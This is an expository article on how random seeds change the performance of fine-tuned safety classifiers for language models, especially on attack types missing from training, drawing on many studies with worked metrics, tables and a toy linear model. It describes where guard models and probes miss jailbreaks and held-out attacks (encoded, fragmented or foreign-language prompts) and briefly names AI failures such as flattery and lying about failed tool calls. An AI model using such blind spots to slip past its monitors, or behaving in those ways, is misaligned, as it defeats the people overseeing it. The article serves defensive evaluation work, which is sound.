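# How random seeds change the performance of fine-tuned safety classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

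## Safety classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and random seeds

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that developers use to filter a language model's inputs or outputs by labelling them as harmful or harmless. Harmful inputs include plain requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions planted in a message, web page or email so that the language model follows them instead of its operator's). Most guard models are fine-tuned, meaning that a developer takes a model pretrained on a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples.

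Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the starting values of some weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can score the same on test data that resemble the training data, but quite differently on kinds of attack that the training data lacked. This matters to anyone who compares two training methods or chooses a model to deploy based on one published score.

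### What a guard model takes in and puts out

Shire and Kim (2026) describe the simplest arrangement in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors. The detector receives one string of text and returns either a yes-or-no decision or a number that the system converts into one. The gateway blocks a flagged input and forwards the rest unchanged. The detector keeps no memory of earlier requests and has no access to the language model's answer. A missed attack therefore reaches the model, while a false alarm stops a legitimate request for good.

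One of the three common forms of guard model is an encoder, a fairly small network that turns text into a vector and does not generate text. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fine-tuned an encoder to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. DeBERTa reads up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a small added network, the classification head, converts the resulting vector into two numbers, one per class. The label is the class with the larger number. The encoder's weights came from pretraining, but the head and the layer just before it were new, so they started from random values.

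A guard model can also be a language model that writes its verdict. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set an early template for this design in *Llama Guard* by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The input contains a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories violated if the content is unsafe. The probability of the first word serves as a score. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) added a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. One variant of its guard has a classification head that judges an answer token by token, so an operator can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

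The third form, the probe, is a small classifier trained on activations, the vectors that a language model computes internally as it processes a text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe multiplies each token's vector by a set of learned weights and averages the results. Because the monitored model computes the activations anyway, running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a second language model as a judge.

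That saving makes the probe dependent on its host model. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe cannot screen a prompt before the host starts processing it, and cannot protect a closed model whose activations are inaccessible. Guards that write out a verdict avoid these limits but respond far more slowly than encoders or probes.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Akhi's test set contains 811 attacks and 418 harmless prompts. These are the classifier's decision counts, averaged over three runs and rounded to whole prompts.

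| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks (811) | 533 | 278 |
| Harmless prompts (418) | 24 | 394 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags: 533 / 811 = 65.7%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, here 24 / 418 = 5.7%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, 533 / 557 = 95.7%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure:

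F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 77.9%

F1 can be misleading because it does not count the 394 harmless prompts that the classifier correctly let through. A rule that flags every input has a false positive rate of 100%, yet its F1 on this test set is 79.5%, higher than the trained classifier's. Accuracy, the share of all prompts labelled correctly, depends on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts. The flag-everything rule has an accuracy of 66.0% because 66.0% of the test prompts are attacks.

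All these figures presuppose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an input. Akhi set it at a probability of 0.5. Operators who can tolerate only so many false alarms often work backwards from that limit, and Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the procedure as

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of a set of harmless prompts,

where α is the false-positive budget. With a budget of 5% and 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold goes where 50 of them score above it. Thresholds tuned on validation data can themselves change with the seed: Shire and Kim found values from 0.01 to 0.904 for one DeBERTa recipe trained under five seeds.

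AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But it averages over every possible false positive rate, including rates that no operator would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored benign and malicious prompts, on jailbreaks that end in an adversarial suffix. With Llama 2 as the host model, AUROC was 0.942, yet at a threshold set for a 5% false positive budget, MTK caught only 11.4% of the attacks. When the actual false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, it caught all of them. Most of the attacks had scores just under the threshold, and when scores cluster like that, a small shift from any cause, including a new seed,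 can take a detector from missing nearly all attacks to catching all of them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different source, such as a type of attack absent from training. A change from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data is called a distribution shift.

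Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how such a shift affects classifiers of malicious prompts. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, ranging from password-extraction attempts to ordinary office email, and trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In the usual test, five-fold cross-validation, all the prompts are shuffled together and split into five parts, and each part is used once to test a probe trained on the other four. The probe's AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains the probe on every dataset except one and tests it on the one left out. Fomin had merged two near-identical datasets, so this took 17 rounds, and the pooled AUROC was 0.912. Given a random pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe ranks the harmless prompt above the harmful one about 4 times in 1,000 under cross-validation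 and about 88 times in 1,000 under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

Scores also dropped for three other host models, including from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen 3.5 2B, the smallest. These scores are averages, and results varied considerably between datasets. With Llama as host, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, both held-out datasets. It also caught 98.9% of a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them.

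The way researchers build such benchmarks probably explains part of the gap. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier that recognises a prompt as coming from one of them can infer its label. A second classifier, trained on the same Llama activations to name the dataset, was right 89.1% of the time. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. In a version of the probe built on features that researchers can inspect one at a time, deleting the features most dependent on particular datasets changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of datasets, since a held-out dataset made in the same way as the others is not very unfamiliar. None of the rounds includes an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

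Chance had almost no effect on this result. Fomin's probe is a logistic regression, whose training objective has a single best solution, and the solver reaches it without random steps. The shift alone therefore explains the fall from 0.996 to 0.912. A classifier whose training involves random choices also performs worse under the shift, and the drop may vary between training runs.

"Out-of-distribution detection" can mean recognising harm in unfamiliar inputs, which is a guard model's task and the main subject here, or recognising that an input is unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset and held back seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, flattery and lying about failed software calls.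 A guard based on Gemma 2 9B, with its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations and an average of 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar kinds.

Adding an unfamiliarity detector, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the safe training conversations, raised the average over the seven kinds to 38.1%. (The paper's averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, also count the familiar unsafe conversations.) But when Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined system flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6%. Developers can evidently fix such errors once they know about them, but the Swahili result also shows that detecting unfamiliar conversations is very different from detecting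 unsafe ones.

### What a seed fixes, and how to describe several runs

A random seed is the starting point for the formula a computer uses to produce random numbers. In a typical fine-tuning run, the seed determines the initial weights of any new layers, the order of the training examples, and which parts of the network are switched off at each step by a technique called dropout. It does not change the pretrained weights, the labelled data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) or the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). These four make up the training recipe. Runs of the same recipe with different seeds are called replicates, and each run produces a checkpoint, a set of weights that a developer can release.

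In practice, what a seed changes depends on the code. In one of Akhi's experiments, the seed also determined which 24 extra attack examples were added to the training set. In MTK, one number determines the stored reference prompts, the attacks sampled for the test and the random parts of the scoring model, so changing the seed changes the test as well as the detector. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues train their probes on the whole dataset at every step, so the order of examples has no influence and the variation comes from the random starting weights. Even so, the results varied widely, especially for probes more complex than a linear one.

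Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same checkpoint, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Akhi repeated a set of three runs with the same configuration, and average accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 75.5% for the first set. The listed configuration includes the seeds, so rounding may explain the difference.

The mean, standard deviation and range usually summarise a set of runs. If three replicates reach accuracies of 72%, 75% and 78%, the mean is 75%. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean. To calculate it, one squares each run's deviation, adds up the squares, divides by the number of runs minus one, and takes the square root, which gives 3 percentage points here. (Some software divides by the number of runs instead, which makes the result 18% smaller with three runs.) The range is the gap between the lowest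 and highest scores, in this case 6 points, and adding runs can widen it but never narrow it. When some runs score very well and others very badly, the range is more informative than the mean. On the model Mistral 7B, for example, MTK's recall on suffix jailbreaks ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed.

In Akhi's experiments, accuracy was 100.0% under all three seeds when the test prompts came from a random split of the training pool. When Akhi withheld three attack types from training (encoded text, instructions split into fragments, and prompts in other languages), mean accuracy fell to 75.5% and the standard deviation across seeds rose from zero to 3.3 points. The three checkpoints scored the same on familiar prompts but differed on unfamiliar ones, a condition known as underspecification.

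Akhi also tested a published classifier from the security company ProtectAI on the full harder test set, including harmless prompts and familiar attacks. It reached an accuracy of 93.6%. Akhi reports no spread for it, reasoning that a downloaded classifier is deterministic. The checkpoint does give the same output for the same prompt every time, but the same training recipe might have produced a better or worse checkpoint with another seed. A three-point lead would therefore be much harder to interpret, but ProtectAI's lead of 18 points is more than five times the standard deviation of Akhi's own runs, so the seed is unlikely to explain it. Akhi's explanation, that ProtectAI trained on a wider range of attacks, is more plausible.

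Readers also can't assume that a published run is typical. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK under 50 seeds on each of four host models and ranked the runs by average AUROC. The officially released seeds ranked second on one model and first on the other three. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose those seeds, but seeds chosen without looking at the results would almost never rank this high on all four models.

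A company that installs a particular checkpoint can test that checkpoint without testing others trained the same way with different seeds. A researcher who claims that one training method beats another needs to know how much the score would change with a different seed, because the score of one run may reflect the seed as well as the method.

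## How the seed changes a fine-tuning run

### Where chance enters

Everyone who downloads a pretrained model starts fine-tuning from the same weights. Pretraining also has random seeds, and *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that they explained about 90% of the variance after fine-tuning. But these seeds are fixed for a developer who uses one published model.

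The first random numbers go into the new classification head. BERT-large, an encoder with 340 million weights, needs only 2,048 new ones for a two-way decision, or 0.0006% of the total. The usual code draws them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. These few numbers affect all the others, because training moves each weight according to its gradient, which gives the direction that reduces the loss. Let h be the vector that the encoder produces for a text, W the head's weights, p the predicted probabilities of the two classes, and y the correct label written as a 0 and a 1. The gradient that reaches the encoder is then

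∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y).

At the first step W is pure chance, so the first push on the pretrained layers is partly chance too.

Next, the code shuffles the training examples and splits them into batches, often of 16. It updates the weights after each batch, and each gradient depends on the weights from earlier updates, so the same examples in a different order lead to different final weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, typically rises from zero over the first tenth of the updates (the warmup) and then falls back to zero, so an example's influence also depends on when it appears in the run.

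Dropout adds randomness at every training step by switching off a random 10% of the network's internal values in BERT's usual settings. One seed does not always control every source of randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout, but a separate random generator shuffled the data into the same order for all three seeds.

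Rounding on a graphics processor (GPU) can vary even under a fixed seed, because the order of additions can change. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the sum is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the sum is 1.01. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 non-deterministic training runs of one small network produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

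Such differences begin in the last digits of the computed values, but training amplifies them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that small changes to the initial weights produce large changes in the final ones. Rounding in a low-level GPU library could matter as much as a new initialisation. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports a similar result for image classifiers, whose test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different ones.

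Developers can remove this source of variation with deterministic software settings, but only if every run uses the same type of GPU. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained prompt-safety classifiers with 400 million weights and found that their software's deterministic mode made runs exactly repeatable with no added overhead. Different types of GPU split up the sums differently, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that the resulting models can have similar accuracy but very different predictions.

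### Separating initial weights from data order

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of the classification head's initial weights and the order of the training data by giving each its own seed. They trained BERT-large on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks were to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a film review is positive (SST). For each of the first three, they combined 25 seeds for the head with 25 for the data order, which took 625 runs. For SST, which has far more training data, they used 15 of each, for a total of 2,100 runs across the four tasks.

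To measure the effect of data order, they calculated the standard deviation of validation scores among runs that shared the same initial weights, then averaged it over all the sets of initial weights. To measure the effect of the initial weights, they did the same with runs that shared the same data order. The table gives the standard deviations in points on a 100-point scale.

| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
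|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same initial weights, different data orders | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Same data order, different initial weights | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |
| All runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two factors contribute about equally. The table also shows that neither explains much by itself. Fixing the initial weights on MRPC removes only about a tenth of the variance. If those weights determined the score, runs that shared them would score alike and the first row would be close to zero. Most of the spread comes from the particular combination of initial weights and data order, plus the effects of dropout and rounding. One run per combination is not enough to separate the effect of the combination from those of dropout and rounding.

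A similar pattern appears in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which trained a model of 300 million weights from scratch. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. These are rough estimates from five runs each, but they fit the finding that training amplifies small differences. Once one source of chance has changed the course of a run, a second adds little variation. By these figures, varying a seed that leaves the data order unchanged, as in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, would understate the spread only slightly.

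Varying only the head's initial weights can understate the spread between runs. Bouscarrat, Bonnefoy and colleagues (2021), in *AMU-EURANOVA at CASE 2021 Task 1*, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to extract details of protests from news reports, with 20 runs per condition. On their evaluation data, the standard deviation was 1.01 points when only the data order varied, 0.63 when only the head's initial weights varied, and 0.97 when both did, so in this case data order accounted for nearly all the spread. On the Spanish test data, the two sources had almost the same effect when varied alone, with standard deviations of 3.43 for data order and 3.28 for initial weights.

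Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds differ significantly on every task. Their test is too lenient because it compares seeds chosen for having the highest and lowest scores. Among 25 equally good seeds, the best and worst would typically differ at about p = 0.005 by chance, which is similar to the p-values of 0.003 to 0.011 for data order on the three small tasks. The evidence that some initial weights are better is stronger, with a p-value of 0.000002 on MRPC and one set of head weights that ranked among the top three on all four tasks. But when Alderete and colleagues trained one encoder in two ways with the same 15 seeds, the scores had a correlation of −0.36, so a seed that did well under one method had no advantage under the other.

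### Why some runs fail

Much of the spread on the three small tasks came from runs that had learned almost nothing. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, call a run failed if its final accuracy is no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives 53% on RTE. Earlier researchers had blamed these failures on either small training sets or catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases abilities the model learned in pretraining.

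To test the second explanation, Mosbach and colleagues measured how well the models from three failed and three successful RTE runs could still predict missing words, the task BERT was pretrained on. The failed models had become much worse at it. Restoring the pretrained weights in about the top 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. The successful models had also forgotten something in their top layers, though far less. The training loss of the failed runs stayed close to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the value for guessing between two labels, so learning RTE did not cause their forgetting, which looks like a side effect of the failure.

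To test the other explanation, that small datasets cause failed runs, Mosbach and colleagues cut three training sets to 1,000 examples and trained with 25 seeds on each. After the usual three epochs (passes through the data), many more runs failed than with the full sets. But three epochs of 1,000 examples amount to fewer than 200 updates. When they trained on the small sets for as many updates as on the full ones, only one run failed across all three tasks, though average scores were still lower, as expected with less data. Small datasets thus lead to failed runs mainly because they shorten training.

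They found that the immediate cause of failure was the gradients, which in a failed run were large in the top layers but close to zero in the lower ones, so most of the network stopped learning. In a successful run, the gradients were small for about the first 70 updates and then grew, ending almost a hundred times larger than in the failed run.

Both Mosbach and colleagues and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, traced the problem to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The standard choice, Adam, keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares:

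m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t²

Here g_t is the gradient at update t, and β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects for this by adjusting the learning rate α:

α_t = α √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

Adam then subtracts α_t m_t / (√v_t + ε) from the weights, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. BERT's original code used α instead of α_t, which omits the bias correction, and several popular libraries copied this code. Without the correction, the first update is 3.2 times the intended size, the tenth 6.5 times, the hundredth 3.2 times and the thousandth 1.3 times. Warmup offsets part of the error. Training on a large dataset takes so many updates that the error hardly matters, but on RTE a run in Zhang and colleagues' setup ends after about 230 updates, when each update is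 still more than twice the intended size.

Zhang and colleagues trained with 50 seeds per task, with and without the correction. On RTE, 48% of the uncorrected runs finished below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread in results on all four tasks. They list Dodge and colleagues among those who used the uncorrected optimiser, so the large standard deviations from the 2,100 runs partly reflect this flaw and are not a guide to the seed's effect under present-day settings.

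For small datasets, Mosbach and colleagues recommend using bias correction and training for 20 epochs instead of three, so that the training loss falls almost to zero. The learning rate warms up to 0.00002 over the first 10% of the updates, then declines linearly to zero. They compared this recipe with BERT's default settings and with Mixout, a method that randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training. Their results are means and standard deviations over 25 seeds. The scores are accuracy for RTE, F1 for MRPC and, for CoLA, a correlation multiplied by 100, on which guessing scores 0.

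| | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 51.9 ± 20.9 |
| Recommended recipe | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

The RTE column shows that a standard deviation can be misleading when some runs fail. If a share f of the runs fails and failed runs score d points below the rest, the failures alone produce a standard deviation of d√(f(1 − f)), which is highest when half the runs fail. Under the default settings, the mean was below the 53% achieved by always guessing the same label, so most runs must have failed, with similar scores. The standard deviation rose when mixout prevented many of these failures.

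Zhang and colleagues examined two further possible causes of variation between seeds: too little training, and top layers of BERT that are too specialised for the pretraining task. To test the second, they replaced the weights in up to six of the top layers, out of 24 in total, with random ones before fine-tuning. With the corrected optimiser and three epochs, this raised accuracy on RTE from 69.5% to 72.6% and reduced the standard deviation from 2.5 to 1.6 points, even though the seed then determined millions more weights. Longer training alone gave 72.3% with a standard deviation of 1.9. On 1,000 examples from MNLI, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, random top layers raised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.4% and reduced the standard deviation from 4.2 to 0.6. On the full CoLA data, however, both remedies slightly increased the spread.

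The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Zhang and colleagues call the missing correction the main cause of failed runs, while Mosbach and colleagues treat it as one cause of vanishing gradients and found that a smaller learning rate with longer training also works. The evidence fits both accounts, since each remedy either prevents the oversized early updates or gives the model time to recover from them. The missing correction also explains why Mixout had seemed so useful, because Mixout's advantage became smaller and less consistent once Zhang and colleagues restored the correction.

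### Differences among runs that succeed

A developer can easily catch a failed run. The training loss barely moves, and the resulting guard model gives nearly every prompt the same label, which shows up on any in-distribution validation set. The developer then discards the checkpoint and trains again.

Successful runs still differ in performance. Mosbach and colleagues trained ten successful RTE runs for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero, and development-set accuracy still varied noticeably between them. Under their recommended recipe, the standard deviation on RTE is 2.7 points, or seven or eight of the 278 development examples. Training loss can't be used to tell which of these runs is better. A validation set can rank them, but only on inputs like those it contains. Mosbach and colleagues cite work by McCoy and others on BERT models that score similarly on a familiar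 test set but generalise very differently.

Published standard deviations often mix the two kinds of difference. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with ten seeds on twelve tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. Their table labels the spread "VAR", but the figures are standard deviations because the formula includes a square root. They range from 0.06 points on QQP, which has more than 360,000 training examples, to 16.8 on COPA, which has 400. Training-set size explains only part of this variation (its correlation with the standard deviation is −0.39). MultiRC, for example, has 27,000 training examples but a standard deviation of 13.3.

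Results in an earlier version of the study, by Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), suggest that failed runs are the reason. That version used five seeds and reported recall as well as accuracy. On MultiRC, mean recall was 68.2% with a standard deviation of 38.2 points, and mean accuracy was 79.0% with a standard deviation of 12.2. These figures are almost exactly what we would expect if four runs had nearly identical scores, with about 84% accuracy and 85% recall, and the fifth never gave the positive label and had 57% accuracy.

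RTE, which is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, is another example. Bui and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.5 points with the GLUE settings and 16.7 with the SuperGLUE settings, although the task is the same and the training sets are about the same size. Zhou and colleagues list a learning rate twice as high for the SuperGLUE version, so the larger spread probably reflects the learning rate more than the task.

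Runs with equal scores can also make different mistakes. Bui and colleagues measure this with consistency, the share of test examples on which two runs give the same label, averaged over all 45 pairs of their ten runs. They also report correct consistency, the share on which both runs are right. With two possible labels, the measures are linked by

mean accuracy = correct consistency + (1 − consistency) / 2,

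because whenever two runs disagree, exactly one of them is right. On MRPC, consistency was 92.9%, correct consistency 86.8% and mean accuracy 90.3%. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.9 points, yet two runs disagreed on 7.1% of the examples. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the score. They would matter to the user of a guard model, since each one is a prompt that one checkpoint blocks and another lets through.

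Many researchers could not see such differences in their own results because they used only one seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) reviewed 85 language-processing articles from 2015 to 2021 and found that 24 used a single fixed seed. The true share was probably higher, since Bethard searched only for articles containing the phrase "random seed". Bui and colleagues cite Bethard's count as a reason for their study.

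### Larger models, adapters and written verdicts

Most of this evidence comes from encoders with a few hundred million weights, while many current guard models are language models with billions. Size alone does not determine how much the seed matters. Among the older encoders, BERT-large was unstable, but the smaller BERT-base was not. When Bui and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, which is about nine times the size of RoBERTa-large, the standard deviation was lower on ten of the twelve tasks.

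They attribute this mainly to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and is common for large models. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. The seed still matters from the first update because the gradient for B is sGAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full matrix. The random values in A therefore determine the directions in which the layer's weights can first change.

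The comparison between RoBERTa and Llama can't isolate the effect of LoRA, because the two models also differ in size, design and pretraining. Alderete and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same encoder with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using 15 seeds for each, on Aegis 2.0, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning changed 396 million weights and LoRA about 8 million, plus a new head in both cases. At conventional learning rates, the standard deviation on the in-distribution test was 2.0 points for LoRA and 0.4 for full fine-tuning. At a quarter of those rates, which had worked best in a search on validation data, it was 0.65 for LoRA and 0.6 for full fine-tuning. At five times the conventional rate, LoRA's standard deviation was 11.8 over five seeds. As with BERT, the spread depended heavily on the size of the updates, and training fewer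 weights did not reduce it.

A small spread in accuracy doesn't imply stable predictions in large models either. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 7.4 points for RoBERTa and 1.6 for Llama, but Llama's predictions were less consistent (81.1%) than RoBERTa's (86.8%). This is partly because Llama was less accurate on this task, which leaves more room for disagreement. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry built on a seven-billion-parameter model with a compressed form of LoRA. Its average scores for four sizes of training set differed by one test item in 1,000, but runs that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 in 1,000.

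Guards that write their verdict, such as Llama Guard, reuse the language model's existing output layer instead of adding a new head. Full fine-tuning therefore involves no random initial weights, and runs can differ only through data order, dropout if the recipe uses it, and rounding. Alderete and colleagues tested this case with a decoder, the type of model that generates text. Over 15 seeds, the fully fine-tuned version that wrote "safe" or "unsafe" had an in-distribution standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the same decoder with a new, randomly initialised head. Fifteen runs are too few to establish from this difference that written verdicts increase the spread, but removing the random head clearly did not eliminate it. With LoRA, where both versions included the adapter's own random weights, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for the written verdict and 1.8 for the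 head.

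## Why runs that agree on familiar data disagree on new data

### Underspecification

Akhi's three checkpoints scored the same on familiar prompts but not on unfamiliar ones, which is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source.

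Let P be the distribution of the training data and ℓ the loss. The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on fresh examples from P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The same pipeline can return different classifiers whose risk is close to the minimum. A good score on an in-distribution test shows that a classifier is one of these, but not which one. If they treat unfamiliar inputs differently, an arbitrary detail such as the seed determines how the classifier behaves after deployment.

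A classifier can also fail on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. If the marks reflect things the doctor knew and the photograph does not show, the best classifier for the training source has to use them, and it will do badly on unmarked skin under every seed. When the problem is underspecification, F* includes classifiers that would handle the new inputs well, but nothing in training favours them. Repeating training with different seeds helps to separate the two problems, because a conflict like the one over ink marks lowers all the runs' scores by a similar amount, while underspecification spreads them out. Many real shifts both lower the scores and spread them out.

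D'Amour and colleagues looked for such a spread by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier, 30 times from one pretrained checkpoint, changing the seed and the way the new weights were drawn. They tested all the runs on artificially degraded copies of the test photos and on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across runs.

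| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones. A larger drop in accuracy did not always come with a larger spread. Altered contrast reduced ResNet-50's accuracy most but produced only a third of the spread that pixelation did. BiT's runs shared their pretrained weights, as the replicates of a guard model do. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every degraded set, but its runs differed more under altered contrast. Accuracy on ordinary photos did not reliably predict which runs would be most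 accurate on degraded ones. For pixelated photos, choosing the run that did best on ordinary photos, out of 50, would have been little better than choosing one at random.

### A linear example

A model with two weights is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a guard scores each prompt on two features. The first, x₁, is intent: +1 if the prompt asks for something harmful and −1 if it does not. The second, x₂, is wording, on a scale from −1 for ordinary language to +1 for typical attack vocabulary. The guard flags a prompt when

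w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0.

In the training data, every harmful prompt uses attack vocabulary and every harmless one uses ordinary language, so x₂ always equals x₁. The score on this data is therefore S·x₁, where S = w₁ + w₂ is the sum of the weights. Their difference, d = w₁ − w₂, has no effect on this score.

Gradient descent therefore never changes d. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, the gradient is g·x₁ for the first weight and g·x₂ for the second. These are equal because x₁ = x₂ on familiar prompts, so each update changes both weights by the same amount. S moves to the value that minimises the loss, say 4, and d stays at its random starting value. After training, all seeds give the same score to any given familiar prompt, so no in-distribution test, however large, can reveal a difference between them.

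On new data, suppose the wording feature becomes r times the intent feature, so x₂ = r·x₁. Substituting w₁ = (S + d)/2 and w₂ = (S − d)/2 gives the new score:

x₁ · [S(1 + r) + d(1 − r)] / 2

The guard now gets every prompt right if the bracket is positive and every prompt wrong if it is negative. We assume the starting value of d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

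| r | Mean score of a harmful prompt | Standard deviation across seeds | Share of seeds that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.003% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 9% |
| −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 28% |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

At r = 0, all prompts have neutral wording, and almost every seed still works because the intent feature is enough. At r = −1, harmful requests come in ordinary language and harmless prompts are full of attack vocabulary, as a company's security training material might be. Half the seeds fail. At r = −0.5, the 9% that fail are the seeds whose weight on vocabulary is more than twice their weight on intent. The shift lowers the mean score, which is the same for all seeds, and also increases the influence of d, which varies between seeds.

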